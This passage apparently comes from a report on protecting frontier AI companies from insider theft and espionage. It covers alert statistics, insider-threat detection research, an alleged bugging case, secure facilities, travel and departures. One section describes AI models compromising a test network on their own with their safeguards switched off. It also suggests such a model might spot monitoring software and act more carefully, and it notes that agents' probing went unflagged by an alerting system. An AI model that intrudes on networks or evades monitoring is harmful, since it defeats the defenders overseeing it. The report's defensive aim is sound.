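| Decoy files, 0.001% false alarms, catching 30% of thefts | 7.5 | 0.6 | 1 in 14 |

Reducing the number of people with access helps with detection as well as prevention. The improvement in the third row comes from knowing where a theft of valuable material would have to start. If the 200 people were no more likely to steal than anyone else, the company would have fewer alerts to read, but the same share of them would be real.

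A decoy is a file that looks valuable but that nobody needs for their work, such as a document describing an invented training method. Opening one is therefore suspicious. Decoys miss thieves who know exactly what they want, so the table uses an assumed detection rate of only 30%. But decoys produce only seven or eight alerts a year, so an investigator can spend days on each. Search indexers, backup software and AI agents also open files that no person has asked for, so the company has to exclude or identify these programs first.

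Combining signals can reduce false alarms without missing many more thefts. Suppose one signal detects unusual uploads, another detects unusual logins, and each fires on 90% of thefts and 1% of ordinary days. Either signal alone would produce 7,500 false alerts a year. If the signals are independent and the company acts only when both fire, it would catch 81% of thefts and get 0.01 × 0.01 × 750,000 = 75 false alerts a year.

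Signals are rarely that independent. An engineer who flies to a conference may log in from an unusual place and upload slides on the same day. If the login signal also fires on 10% of the days when the upload signal gives a false alarm, the total returns to 750. The best pairs combine signals that have different innocent causes. Ding's badge scans in California and his laptop's network address in China would have been a good pair, because he could not be in both places at once.

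Adding up evidence over months also helps, because a thief who steals slowly gives the company many chances to detect the theft. If each upload had an independent 5% chance of raising an alert, a thief who made 20 uploads would have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of triggering at least one. But Ding used the same method repeatedly, and software that misses a method once will probably miss it again.

### Detection experiments

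These calculations depend on how often detectors catch thieves, and researchers have little real data to measure this. Companies rarely discover malicious insiders and almost never publish their logs. Many experiments therefore use the CERT insider threat data, which Carnegie Mellon University created by simulating an organisation's staff. It contains records of logins, emails, web visits, file activity and removable drive use, plus a few acted-out thefts and other attacks.

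In *Deep Learning for Unsupervised Insider Threat Detection in Structured Cybersecurity Data Streams* (2017), Tuor, Kaplan and colleagues tested neural networks on a dataset with 4,000 simulated staff, 516 days of activity and five insider attacks. The networks learned what normal activity looked like, without any examples of attacks, and scored each user's day by how far it departed from normal. They outperformed older statistical methods. With the best model, malicious events scored at the 95.5th percentile on average.

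The model narrows the search considerably but doesn't come close to identifying a thief, because 4.5% of activity still scored higher than a typical thief's. At a company with 3,000 staff, an analyst working down from the most suspicious person would have to clear roughly 130 colleagues a day before reaching a typical thief.

More recent work uses language models, which can also explain why a pattern looks suspicious. *Audit-LLM* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2024) divides the job among several AI agents. One splits the investigation into smaller questions, another writes tools to search the logs, and two others reach separate verdicts and debate them until they agree. The system outperformed earlier methods on two versions of the CERT data and on a third public dataset. Companies have also begun using language models on real cases. OpenAI has used its own to identify a suspect.

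High scores on the CERT data may not carry over to a real company. One popular version of the dataset has 70 malicious insiders among 1,000 users, or 7%, while a company with two thieves among 3,000 staff would have about 0.07%. If a detector flagged every insider and 1% of honest users, about 88% of the people it flagged in the dataset would be insiders, compared with about 6% at the company.

The simulated attacks also follow clearer patterns than real ones. In one CERT scenario, an employee who has never used removable drives or worked late starts doing both, then leaves the company. A model can learn to detect that combination but miss someone like Ding, who used a browser and whose note-taking was not a change in his behavior. Simulated staff behave more predictably than real ones, who change projects, work through the night before a deadline and ask AI agents to open a thousand files.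 Repeated testing on the same few scenarios makes the problem worse, because researchers keep the designs that do well on those scenarios.

A company can get better evidence of how well a detector works by running it silently on the company's own logs and counting the false alarms. The company can also estimate how many thefts the detector would catch by having authorised staff imitate several kinds of theft with harmless files. These tests don't show how a real thief would behave, but they at least try the detector against the company's real background activity.

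### AI intruders and the UK network test

Detection also has to keep up with AI systems that break into networks. On 1 December 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy is the hardest simulated company network the institute has built, with stronger security than its earlier networks and no deliberately planted way in. Both of the OpenAI models in the title compromised it without human help in every run they completed. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

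GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The institute had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now.

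No security team was monitoring the network, so the test does not show how well detection would have worked. An intruder that tries one method after another usually creates a lot of suspicious activity. At a real company, endpoint detection and response (EDR) software might have raised an alert in the first ten minutes, and an analyst might have isolated the machine before the model got further. Or the model might have noticed the EDR software and acted more carefully.

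The AI Security Institute had acknowledged the same gap in April, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an easier simulated attack. The institute pointed out that the simulated network had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that the test did not penalize the model for actions that would set off alerts. It planned to add endpoint detection and real-time incident response to future tests, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*.

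The AI Security Institute let AI agents look for weaknesses in a copy of its own systems, with the same detection tools as the originals. It reports that a basic commercial alerting system did not flag any of the agents' activity as a security event. The exercise tested one product in one organisation, and the agents had permission to be there. Still, it suggests that a company shouldn't assume its alerts will detect an AI intruder until it has tested them against one.

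A fast attack can finish before anyone responds, even if it is detected. If nobody reads alerts between 6 p.m. and 9 a.m., an attack as fast as the quickest run could start at 6 p.m. and finish before midnight. A company therefore needs analysts at all hours or software that isolates laptops automatically.

When a laptop is isolated automatically, a false alarm stops an honest employee from working. With the first detector in the table, this would happen to about three honest employees a day. It makes more sense to isolate a laptop automatically only on strong evidence of malware, such as an unknown program reading stored passwords, and to have a person review unusual behaviour by employees. The company can also pause a large transfer until somebody has looked at it, which disrupts an honest employee's work much less than isolating the laptop.

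New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to assume they will be compromised. It recommends monitoring networks and endpoints for suspicious behaviour, layering defences and planning a response. This is sensible advice for AI companies even if the UK models would have done worse against active defenders, because detection then only has to limit intrusions that the other controls failed to prevent.

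### Privacy, labour law and trust

All of this requires the company to record a lot about people who have done nothing wrong. EDR can reveal when someone starts work, which websites they visit and how long they are away from the keyboard. DLP may read a message to a doctor or lawyer. In the calculation above, security staff would also examine an innocent employee's activity 750 times a year.

Legal limits on monitoring staff vary by country and state. American employers can generally monitor their own devices if they tell staff, and New York requires written notice to new employees. Federal labour law protects most private-sector employees when they discuss pay and conditions with each other, whether or not they have a union, so a company can't use its alerts to look for organisers. In Germany, a works council, which represents the staff, has a say before the employer introduces technology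 that can monitor them.

European human rights law also covers how employers monitor staff. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of an employee who lost his job after his employer read his personal messages on a work account. It found that the Romanian courts had not established whether the employer had warned him about the extent of the monitoring or could have used less intrusive means. An AI company with staff in several countries may therefore need different monitoring settings in each.

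Heavy monitoring may also harm security. *Stripped of Agency* (Thiel, Bonner and colleagues, 2021) reports a field study and an experiment showing that monitoring can make people more likely to break rules. The paper attributes this to monitored employees feeling less responsible for their conduct. The effect was weaker among people who thought their organisation treated them fairly. The rule-breaking in such studies is much milder than stealing a model, so the results are weak evidence about spies. But aggrieved employees are a risk in themselves, and security teams depend on employees to report a lost laptop or a strange request from a colleague.

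Staff may also worry that monitoring will expose them if they raise a safety concern. A researcher collecting documents for a regulator can look just like one collecting them for a competitor. If the company's leaders can read the alerts, employees have reason to stay quiet about the problems outsiders most need to know about.

The harm from a stolen model could be very large and irreversible, and only a small number of people can open the weights. This justifies monitoring those people closely when they use the systems that hold weights, but it does much less to justify recording the keystrokes of somebody in marketing. It is also a better justification than the usual one, that a company laptop is for work and the employee agreed to monitoring. Consent means less when an employee would lose their job by refusing, and it doesn't settle how much monitoring is necessary.

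The company can make monitoring easier for employees to accept by limiting who sees the results. Alerts can hide the employee's name from analysts until a second person approves revealing it. The company can log every search of an employee's records, so that an analyst can't look up a former partner unnoticed. It can also forbid managers from using the data to judge performance. The company should not monitor protected whistleblower channels, and somebody independent of its leadership should review any case that involves a report to a regulator. Employees also need to know what the company records. Publishing the broad categories would give a thief little help, but publishing the exact alert thresholds would make it easier to avoid detection.

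How long to keep the logs is a harder compromise. Deleting them quickly protects privacy, but Google found Ding's first uploads only because it still had records from 19 months earlier. If it had kept them for only a year, it would have lost the evidence of the first three batches, nearly half of the documents he took. A company could keep detailed logs for a few months and, for several years, a smaller record of which account sent how much data to which outside service. The smaller record would have shown that Ding was uploading files to a personal account, without storing the contents of his private messages.

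## Securing offices, meeting rooms and travel

EDR and DLP software monitor devices and accounts, so they don't detect a microphone left in a meeting room. A criminal case that began in autumn 2026 alleges this kind of theft at OpenAI.

### The OpenAI recording-device case

On or about 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder behind the television in a San Francisco meeting room that the company's executives used. It was plugged into one of the television's USB ports. The Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) reports that the recorder was hidden in toilet paper and its contents were encrypted. OpenAI determined that it was installed on about 28 September. Meetings in the room often covered unpublished research, product plans and dealings with government.

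Prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national who had been an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025. He has pleaded not guilty, and no jury has heard the evidence.

The room had no camera when the recorder was placed there, according to Tucker (2026), in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*. Cameras elsewhere in the office had recorded Alfozan near the room nearly a dozen times in September, though he had no authority to enter it or join meetings there. OpenAI then added a camera, which the FBI says recorded him entering the room on 5 October and checking behind the television. He allegedly left a bag unattended in a different room the same day. Security staff opened the bag and found his wallet, his identification and a second, similar recorder, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026).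 FBI agents arrested him on 9 October.

OpenAI dismissed him and said it had used its own models to understand the device and trace it to him. In its statement, the company didn't explain how, so it is hard to tell what the models added to the evidence from the footage and the bag. It also said it had evidence that he planned to place more devices around the building, but no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

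Prosecutors have since made broader claims. They say his personal computer held hundreds of audio files, including dozens recorded at OpenAI throughout September, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which relays a CNBC report. If so, the recording began weeks before the device that staff found was installed. Prosecutors also say he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones, according to Moon's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026). This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's statement, because a conversation about research strategy is neither source code nor weights.

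The defence argues that prosecutors have admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia. The two sides also dispute his travel plans. He had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for 12 October, and prosecutors say a Saudi military official paid for his wife and son to leave the day after his arrest. His lawyers reply that he bought the family's tickets more than two weeks before the alleged installation, to spend about two months of paternity leave there (Ortutay and Marcelo, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room*). He had lived in the United States for 15 years and had a citizenship interview scheduled for November.

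Judge Alex Tse refused Alfozan bail on 19 October, then allowed it on 24 November. The bond was $1 million, and Alfozan must wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California (The Jerusalem Post, *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*). "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," Tse said (AFP, *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case*, 2026). Alfozan is charged only with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison, and his trial is due to start on 20 January 2027 (Constantin, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*, 2026). Prosecutors have since asked a judge to return him to custody (KQED, *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*, 2026). His lawyer says he is complying with his release terms (Focal News, *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused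 of Bugging OpenAI HQ*, 3 December 2026).

Whatever the jury decides, somebody put a recorder in that room, and the company's network controls could not have stopped it. Intelligible speech takes up about 16 kilobits per second, or 7.2 megabytes an hour. A 32-gigabyte memory card could store more than 4,000 hours of meetings, about two years' worth at 40 hours a week. Someone can then carry the card out in a pocket, which bypasses egress limits.

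### Dividing the office into zones

The security team first decides which rooms need protection, based on what people discuss in them and what equipment they contain. Model weights are usually stored in a data centre elsewhere, but staff discuss the methods used to produce them in the office, along with plans that a rival or a government might want.

| Zone | Typical rooms | Who may enter | Phones and recorders |
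|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Lobby, event space | Anyone who signs in | Allowed |
| Staff | Ordinary desks, canteen | Employees, and visitors with an escort | Allowed, but no secret recording |
| Restricted | Executive meeting rooms, areas for closely held research | Named people | In lockers outside during sensitive meetings |
| Closed | Rooms with direct access to weights | A few named people, in pairs | Never |

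The restricted zone can match the company's compartments, so that people working on one secret project share a set of rooms. It shouldn't grow much beyond that, because if half the building is restricted, staff will get used to holding doors for colleagues who have forgotten their badges.

Access to information about rooms needs limits too. The complaint alleges that Alfozan used a productivity tool to ask about building addresses, meeting rooms, their capacities and their calendars. Most employees need to know which rooms are free, but they don't need to see that the research leadership meets in a certain room every Monday. A calendar can show that the room is busy and hide all other details. This might have made it harder to work out which room the leadership used, though anyone who works in the building can watch where the executives go.

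### Doors and cameras

A restricted room needs a lock that opens only for the badges on its list. In the OpenAI case, Alfozan allegedly got into a room he had no authority to enter. By 5 October the company was already investigating and may have left the door open on purpose, but somebody had also got in on about 28 September. A lock tied to a short list would have been the ordinary office control most likely to prevent the installation. An insider could still have borrowed a badge or slipped in during a meeting break, but either would have been riskier than walking into an empty room.

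Badges don't stop tailgating, where one person opens the door and another follows. Office turnstiles can detect a second person and sound an alarm. A vestibule with two doors that never open together is stricter, because it admits one person at a time. But if each passage takes ten seconds, 300 people arriving for work would need 50 minutes to get through a single vestibule. It therefore suits a small closed zone better than a main entrance.

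Cameras should cover the doors of restricted rooms. OpenAI's footage placed Alfozan near the room, but walking past a conference room is normal, and many people who sit on the same floor would appear there a dozen times in a month. A camera facing the door would have shown who went in. Software could also compare its footage with the badge log and the room's calendar, and flag any entry that has no matching badge scan or happens when no meeting is scheduled.

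A permanent camera inside the room is harder to justify. It would record whiteboards and screens, so an intruder who took over the camera system would learn more of the company's secrets than a hidden microphone could reveal. It makes more sense to install a camera temporarily when there is a specific suspicion, as OpenAI did.

### Finding hidden devices

A television is a good place to hide a device because it has power, people expect cables behind it, and few people look there. The laptop rules that block unknown USB devices don't apply to it. The company can cover or disable spare ports on screens, conference phones and docking stations, and fit panels with numbered seals over the backs of televisions. It can also photograph the equipment when a technician installs it, so that a guard with no knowledge of electronics can later check it against the photograph.

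Specialist searches, called technical surveillance countermeasures, use several instruments. A spectrum analyser picks up radio signals from transmitting devices. A non-linear junction detector sends out radio waves and detects the distinctive echo of electronic components, even when the device containing them is switched off. Thermal cameras show small sources of heat inside walls or furniture.

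A spectrum analyser can't detect a recorder that only stores sound, because the recorder transmits nothing. Investigators allege that Alfozan researched how to add live listening, which would normally involve a radio signal, but a device can transmit nothing until somebody connects to it. The junction detector works badly near a television, which is itself full of electronic components, so searching by eye with a torch may well work better there.

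Frequent simple checks can also be more useful than rare thorough ones. Suppose somebody plants a recorder at a random moment, inspections take place every *T* days, and each inspection has an independent probability *p* of finding it. The recorder then stays in place for an average of *T*/2 + *T*(1 − *p*)/*p* days. A daily look behind the furniture that finds half of all devices would leave it there for a day and a half on average, while a specialist search every 90 days that finds 95% would leave it for about 50 days.

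Assuming that daily checks are independent of one another overstates how well they work, because a guard who never opens the ceiling will miss a microphone there every time. The most sensitive rooms therefore need both daily checks and specialist searches. Specialists should also search after building work or furniture deliveries and before unusually important meetings.

The recorder behind OpenAI's television was in place for about two days, so daily checks would have shortened the recording only slightly. If prosecutors are right that recordings were made throughout September, regular checks of all the meeting rooms might have exposed the activity weeks earlier, unless someone was taking the recorder home each evening.

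### Phones, visitors and cleaners

Any phone can record a meeting, even without its owner's involvement, because spyware can switch on the microphone. For sensitive meetings, people should leave phones, watches, earbuds and smart glasses in lockers outside. Hearing aids and medical devices need exceptions, ideally arranged before the meeting so that nobody has to explain a health condition at the door. The rule should also cover software such as AI note-takers. When one joins a call, it produces a searchable transcript, and the organiser may not know where the supplier stores it.

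A phone ban wouldn't have kept out a device planted while the room was empty, but it could have made the alleged photographs of confidential files harder to take, depending on where they were taken. DLP software can stop someone from copying a file to a drive, but it can't detect a phone pointed at the screen. Visible watermarks with the reader's name help investigators trace such a photograph if they obtain a copy.

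Visitors should sign in, wear a badge that looks different from an employee's, and stay with their host. Cleaners and maintenance workers need more thought, because they work when rooms are empty and have good reasons to reach behind furniture. Cleaners can clean restricted rooms during the day with an employee present, and the company can escort technicians who install screens and conference equipment. Neither measure would have helped against Alfozan, an employee who was allowed to be in the building.

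### What the strictest facilities add

The US government discusses and stores its most sensitive intelligence in sensitive compartmented information facilities, or SCIFs. Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705) and its technical specifications set the rules for these facilities. A SCIF may be one room or a whole building. A government official has to accredit it before anyone uses it for secret intelligence, so a company can copy the construction but can't accredit its own facility.

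A SCIF's walls, doors and ducts have to keep speech in. The specifications use a sound rating roughly equal to the number of decibels by which a barrier reduces sound. An ordinary room needs a rating of 45, which lets through about 1/30,000 of the sound energy. Someone outside may faintly hear loud speech but can't make out the words. Rooms with loudspeakers, such as video conference rooms, need 50. Sound insulation doesn't stop a recorder inside the room from picking up speech, so SCIFs rely on other rules to keep recorders out. Alarms protect the space when it is empty, and personal electronics generally stay outside.

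Some facilities also need shielding against stray signals, work known by the code name TEMPEST. Electronic equipment gives off weak radio waves that can carry traces of the data it handles. In 1985 the Dutch engineer Wim van Eck showed that fairly cheap equipment could reconstruct the picture on a computer screen from a distance. Metal enclosures and filters on power lines weaken these signals. A shielded cabinet rated at 100 decibels, for example, lets out one ten-billionth of the signal's power.

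The last addition is a rule that nobody may be alone in the room. Planting a device then takes either an accomplice or a moment when the other person isn't paying attention. This rule would probably have prevented the OpenAI recording if the company had applied it to the conference room, but staff would also have needed a second person even to fetch a forgotten notebook.

### What SL5 takes from them

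The SL5 Standard's *Security Architecture Overview* calls for companies to build their facilities to a subset of ICD 705. It uses the SCIF terms "Red Zone" for areas where people may process or store protected information and "Black Zone" for areas with no network path to that information. All hardware on the isolated network, and every place from which someone can use it, must be in a Red Zone. The design also includes a two-door vestibule at every entry point, shielded racks for systems that process protected models, and protected conduits for cables between nearby areas.

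The isolated network can include data centres and remote offices, such as one in San Francisco. Those offices must meet the same physical security rules. Traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic.

Which parts of ICD 705 apply depends on the threats a company is worried about. The overview distinguishes a company that mainly wants to stop theft of weights and cryptographic keys from one that also worries about sabotage, uncontrolled AI or theft of algorithmic ideas. The OpenAI case is a reason to have soundproof meeting rooms even if a company cares only about weights, because the recorder was in a room for talking, though such a company could reasonably read the overview as allowing it to skip them. The overview also suggests that ICD 705 may need additional rules for AI data centres.

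### Whether a research company can work this way

Many scientists already work under similar rules. Nuclear weapons laboratories employ thousands of researchers, and defence contractors run SCIFs next to ordinary offices. Their staff lock up their phones in the morning and discuss certain subjects only inside the secure area. Talented people will therefore not necessarily refuse these conditions, though people who join a weapons laboratory know what to expect, and many AI researchers chose a more open field.

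Finding enough escorts is a bigger obstacle. Under the SL5 design, every workstation on the isolated network is in a Red Zone, where only people at the highest sensitivity level, SenL-5, may be without an escort. Suppose that 200 researchers use that network on a typical day, that 20 of them are at SenL-5, and that one escort can properly watch four people. The other 180 would need 45 escorts, but only the 20 at SenL-5 would qualify. The company would have to put most of its researchers through its deepest vetting or keep most research off the isolated network, and either choice would undermine part of the design. Later versions of the standard could fix this with an intermediate zone for people at SenL-3 or SenL-4.

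Lockers and vestibules also take up time. If 200 people each spend 20 minutes a day at them, the company loses the work of about eight full-time employees, which seems bearable. Researchers are more likely to resent losing the internet at their desks, since looking things up is much of their job. If booking the secure room takes a day, two researchers with an urgent, sensitive problem may instead discuss it over lunch, perhaps in a restaurant.

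A company that can't run its whole office like a SCIF can still run a few rooms that way. The best candidates are the rooms where people work directly with weights and one or two meeting rooms for the most closely held research, with enough capacity to be available at short notice. Most of the rest of the building needs only working badge readers and staff willing to ask strangers who they are visiting. This arrangement wouldn't satisfy SL5, but a company could set it up within months, while shielded buildings take years.

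### Crossing borders with a laptop

A travelling employee works without the office's locks and guards, and usually without colleagues who would notice something odd. The simplest protection is to carry less. For a risky trip, the company lends the traveller a freshly configured laptop and phone with only the files the trip requires and no saved passwords. It also restricts the traveller's access until they return, so that nobody can open model weights or closely held research from a hotel, even with the right security key. Technicians inspect and erase the devices after the trip.

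Border officers may search the devices that employees travel with. US Customs and Border Protection searched about 47,000 travellers' devices in the 2024 fiscal year, out of some 420 million arrivals, or roughly one in 9,000. If officers chose travellers at random, a company whose 2,000 employees each entered the United States twice a year would expect less than one search every two years. But officers don't choose at random, and an engineer from a frontier AI company may interest them more than most passengers do, especially in a country that wants its own frontier models.

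Under US Customs and Border Protection policy, officers can search a device by hand without any suspicion. To connect equipment that copies or analyses the device's contents, they need reasonable suspicion or a national security concern. They may examine what is on the device but not data stored elsewhere, which is a good reason to keep work on the company's servers. US citizens who refuse to unlock a device can still enter the country, though officers may keep the device. Foreign visitors who refuse may be turned away. Other countries have different rules, and some treat refusal as a crime.

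The company can tell employees before they travel how to respond to a border search, so they don't have to work out their legal position on the spot. They should be truthful, say that the device belongs to their employer, ask for the company's lawyer, and not obstruct the officer. They should switch the laptop off completely before reaching the border, because a sleeping laptop may keep its disk-encryption key in memory. If an officer takes the laptop out of sight, the employee should report this and stop using it, and the company should cancel the laptop's credentials. The NASA employee who had to unlock his phone would have had much less to worry about if he had been carrying a loan phone.

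### Hotels, conferences and recruiters

Hotel staff can enter rooms and open safes, so a traveller should keep their laptop with them when possible. If they have to leave it in the room, verified boot and disk encryption protect it reasonably well. Hotel networks are also a risk. In *The Darkhotel APT* (2014), the security company Kaspersky described attackers who took over hotel networks and offered selected business guests fake software updates. Using a phone's mobile connection avoids the hotel's network, and a managed laptop that accepts updates only from the company would reject the fake ones.

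Calls are easier to overlook than documents. Someone who would never leave a confidential document in a hotel lobby may discuss the same material there on a headset. Sensitive calls can usually wait, or a colleague at the office can take them.

Conferences are harder to secure because researchers go there to talk. The experts whom RAND consulted on algorithmic insights worried about careless talk at such events as much as about spies. Agreeing beforehand on what is already public and which subjects are off limits helps a team more than a general instruction to be careful. If a friend from another company asks why a method failed, a researcher can then decline to answer without having to work out, mid-conversation, how much the answer would reveal.

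Most approaches from recruiters are ordinary, and the others can look ordinary too. Prosecutors in the OpenAI case allege that a member of the Saudi royal family was in frequent contact with Alfozan in 2025 and 2026, trying to recruit him for a forthcoming AI initiative (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial*, 2026, citing WIRED). Discussing a job abroad isn't a crime, and AI researchers receive such offers all the time. The company should ask staff in sensitive roles to report offers that come from a foreign government, include payment for "consulting", or involve questions about unpublished work. Employees will report them only if admitting interest in another job doesn't damage their careers.

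### Travel limits on researchers

Some Chinese researchers face much tighter restrictions. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, fearing that they might reveal confidential information or be detained by American authorities. The Information reported soon after that some employees of the Chinese developer DeepSeek could not travel abroad freely and that its parent company was holding their passports. Taiwan changed its law in 2022 to require people who work on certain government-funded core technologies to get approval before visiting mainland China.

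Travel limits give a foreign intelligence service fewer chances to approach or detain someone, but they don't stop a recruiter from sending messages. They also cut people off from conferences and their families, and give researchers a strong reason to leave for good at the first opportunity.

An American company doesn't have a government's powers and has little reason to want them. It can require people with access to weights to give notice of travel, as the SL5 draft does at its two highest levels, and refuse to send them on work trips to particular countries. It should be less restrictive about private trips. An engineer from Riyadh or Shanghai who visits their parents is doing nothing suspicious, and the company can suspend their sensitive access during the trip instead of discouraging it. The same suspension should apply to everyone who goes to the same place, whatever their nationality.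 It also protects the traveller, because someone who can't reach the weights while abroad is a less useful target for coercion.

### Working from home

A home office has no guards or door logs, and the company has little right to inspect it. Relatives, flatmates and visitors may pass through, and there may be a smart speaker in the room. The company can manage the laptop, but it has to assume that someone could overhear a call or photograph the screen. It can reasonably ask employees to use headphones, lock their screens and work behind a closed door.

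The better rule is to allow email, ordinary code and most meetings at home, but keep work that involves weights or the most closely held methods in the office. The login system can enforce this by blocking access to the systems used for that work from anywhere else. Under the SL5 design, nobody can reach the isolated network from outside a Red Zone. A less strict company will have to handle emergencies, such as a training run that fails at three in the morning. It could let the engineer on call restart jobs and read error messages from home, without giving them any way to open or copy the model's files.

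## Handling suspicions and departures

An odd upload, a hidden recorder or a colleague's remark about someone's second job gives a company reason for suspicion, but seldom enough evidence to act on. Most alerts about staff have innocent explanations, so the company needs a procedure that can stop a thief without ruining the career of someone who has done nothing wrong.

### From alert to decision

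1. One person each from security, legal and personnel takes charge and keeps a list of everyone who knows about the case. The suspect's manager joins only if the group needs them, because a manager may warn a friend or start treating the person differently. If a lawyer directs the work, American courts will usually keep much of the group's correspondence out of a later lawsuit.
2. The group preserves evidence. It exports logs and camera footage that would otherwise expire, copies the person's work mailbox and cloud folders, and records a cryptographic fingerprint of each copy and who has held it. Records from company AI accounts belong on the list too, such as the chats at issue in Dorsia's lawsuit against its former engineer.
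3. It limits the person's access quietly. Time-limited permissions can lapse without renewal, a member of the group can become the approver for the person's export requests, and administrators can lower the amount of data the account may send out.
4. Two people interview the employee, one to ask and one to take notes. They should already have searched the employee's history, which Google's investigator had not done when he accepted Linwei Ding's explanation. The company's lawyer explains that they represent the company and not the employee. In California, recording a private conversation requires everyone's consent.
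5. Someone who did not run the investigation decides the outcome, which may be an apology, retraining, narrower access or dismissal. If the person is cleared, they get their access back, and the group tells anyone who had heard of the suspicion.
6. If the evidence points to a crime, the company refers the case to the police, which in the United States usually means the FBI. It should do so before the interview if a foreign government may be involved or weights may have left, since agents can search a home and the company can't.

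Referring a case to the police has drawbacks, because investigators may ask the company to wait and a suspect who fears prosecution will stop answering questions. California's professional rules also forbid the company's lawyers from threatening criminal charges to gain an advantage in a civil dispute.

### Watching longer or cutting access

The group's hardest choice is whether to keep watching the person or cut off their access immediately. Watching can reveal accomplices, show where files are going, or turn up an innocent explanation, but it gives a thief time to finish. Cutting off access stops the copying but alerts the person, who may destroy evidence at home or pass the files on.

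Quiet limits make watching much safer. Suppose there is a one in four chance that an employee is a thief, and that a thief with full access has a 20% chance each day of getting something irreplaceable out. Ten days of watching would carry a 22% risk of losing it. If quiet limits reduce the daily chance to 2%, the risk over ten days falls to about 5%. (The hard part in practice is that nobody knows these numbers.)

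Access to weights should end immediately in either case, since an ordinary office connection can upload a terabyte in about two hours. Watching makes more sense when the suspected method is slow and the company can see it. For example, OpenAI put a camera in its meeting room after staff found the recorder there. If an intruder may be using an honest employee's account, the group should phone the employee, because the intruder may be reading their email.

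When the group does cut access, it has to cut the account and the laptop together, which Google failed to do with Ding.

### A departure, hour by hour

A resignation calls for a similar procedure, even when nobody suspects the employee of anything. Suppose a researcher with access to model weights resigns at 9 a.m. on a Monday and will leave at the end of the following week.

| Time | What the company does |
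|---|---|
| Monday, 9:00 | The manager tells personnel, who tell security |
| 9:30 | Security ends access to weights and closely held methods, and preserves the logs |
| 10:00 to 15:00 | An analyst reviews recent uploads, emails to personal addresses, use of drives, wireless transfers, printing and code downloads |
| 16:00 | Security, legal and personnel decide whether the researcher works through the notice period or spends it at home on full pay |
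| Last day, 14:00 | Exit interview |
| 15:00 | The researcher hands in the laptop, phone, badge and security keys; administrators revoke the account, its sessions and the device certificates together |
| 15:30 | Somebody tries the old logins and confirms that they fail |
| Next working day | A technician images the laptop; teams replace shared passwords and keys |
| 30 days later | An analyst repeats the review and looks for attempts to use old accounts |

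Revoking a researcher's account doesn't remove all of their access. They may know a shared password, have created access keys for automated jobs, or have left an AI agent running on a schedule. With an up-to-date inventory of who created what, removing the remaining access takes about an hour.

Before technicians erase a laptop for its next user, they should image it, which means copying the whole drive, including traces of deleted files, because a dispute may begin months later. *Apple adds more allegations to its trade secrets lawsuit against OpenAI* (Washenko, 2026) reports that Apple is relying on a laptop as proof that a former employee used its proprietary files for OpenAI. The image will probably contain personal material, so the company should seal it, open it only for a recorded reason, and delete it on a fixed date.

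The exit interview works best as an offer of help. Many people have work files at home because a phone synced them or they emailed themselves a document. Most people will say where such files might be if the interviewer asks and promises not to punish an honest answer. The interviewer then reminds the employee that their duty of confidentiality continues after they leave, and explains in writing what they are still free to do, including working for a competitor (California voids most non-compete agreements) and reporting concerns to a regulator.

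Companies can push these reminders too far. In May 2024 Vox reported that departing OpenAI staff risked losing equity they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised, and the company released former employees from the promise.

When a company dismisses someone, administrators should revoke the person's access during the dismissal meeting, since some people take files as soon as they hear the news. Cyberhaven, which sells data-tracking software, reported in 2022 that such incidents roughly doubled on the day companies fired people.

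### The weeks before notice

The procedure starts when someone resigns, which is often too late to prevent theft. A person who plans to take files usually finds a new job first, then copies what they want unnoticed before telling their manager they are leaving.

Research on caught thieves fits this pattern. In *Behavioral Risk Indicators of Malicious Insider Theft of Intellectual Property* (2011), a review for the security company Symantec, Shaw and Stock reported that more than half of people who stole intellectual property took data within a month of leaving. About 65% had already accepted a job with a competitor or started their own company. *Insider Threat Control* (2011), by Hanley and Montelibano of Carnegie Mellon's insider threat centre, also found that many took at least some material within 30 days of leaving. These figures may overstate how often theft happens near departure, because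 employers look hardest at the last month and miss people who stole earlier. The figures are also old, and few of the cases involved AI companies.

The review on the day of resignation therefore has to cover past activity. A company of 2,000 that loses 15% of its staff each year would have 300 departures. At two hours each, the basic reviews would take 600 hours, about a third of one analyst's year. For most staff, 90 days of records should be enough. For people who had access to weights or closely held methods, the analyst should check all the available logs, because Ding's first large upload came 19 months before he resigned.

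Trying to predict resignations is less promising. A company could look for visits to job sites or sales of shares, but many loyal employees do both, and staff who know that the company tracks job-hunting will stop reporting suspicious offers.

### xAI and Xuechen Li

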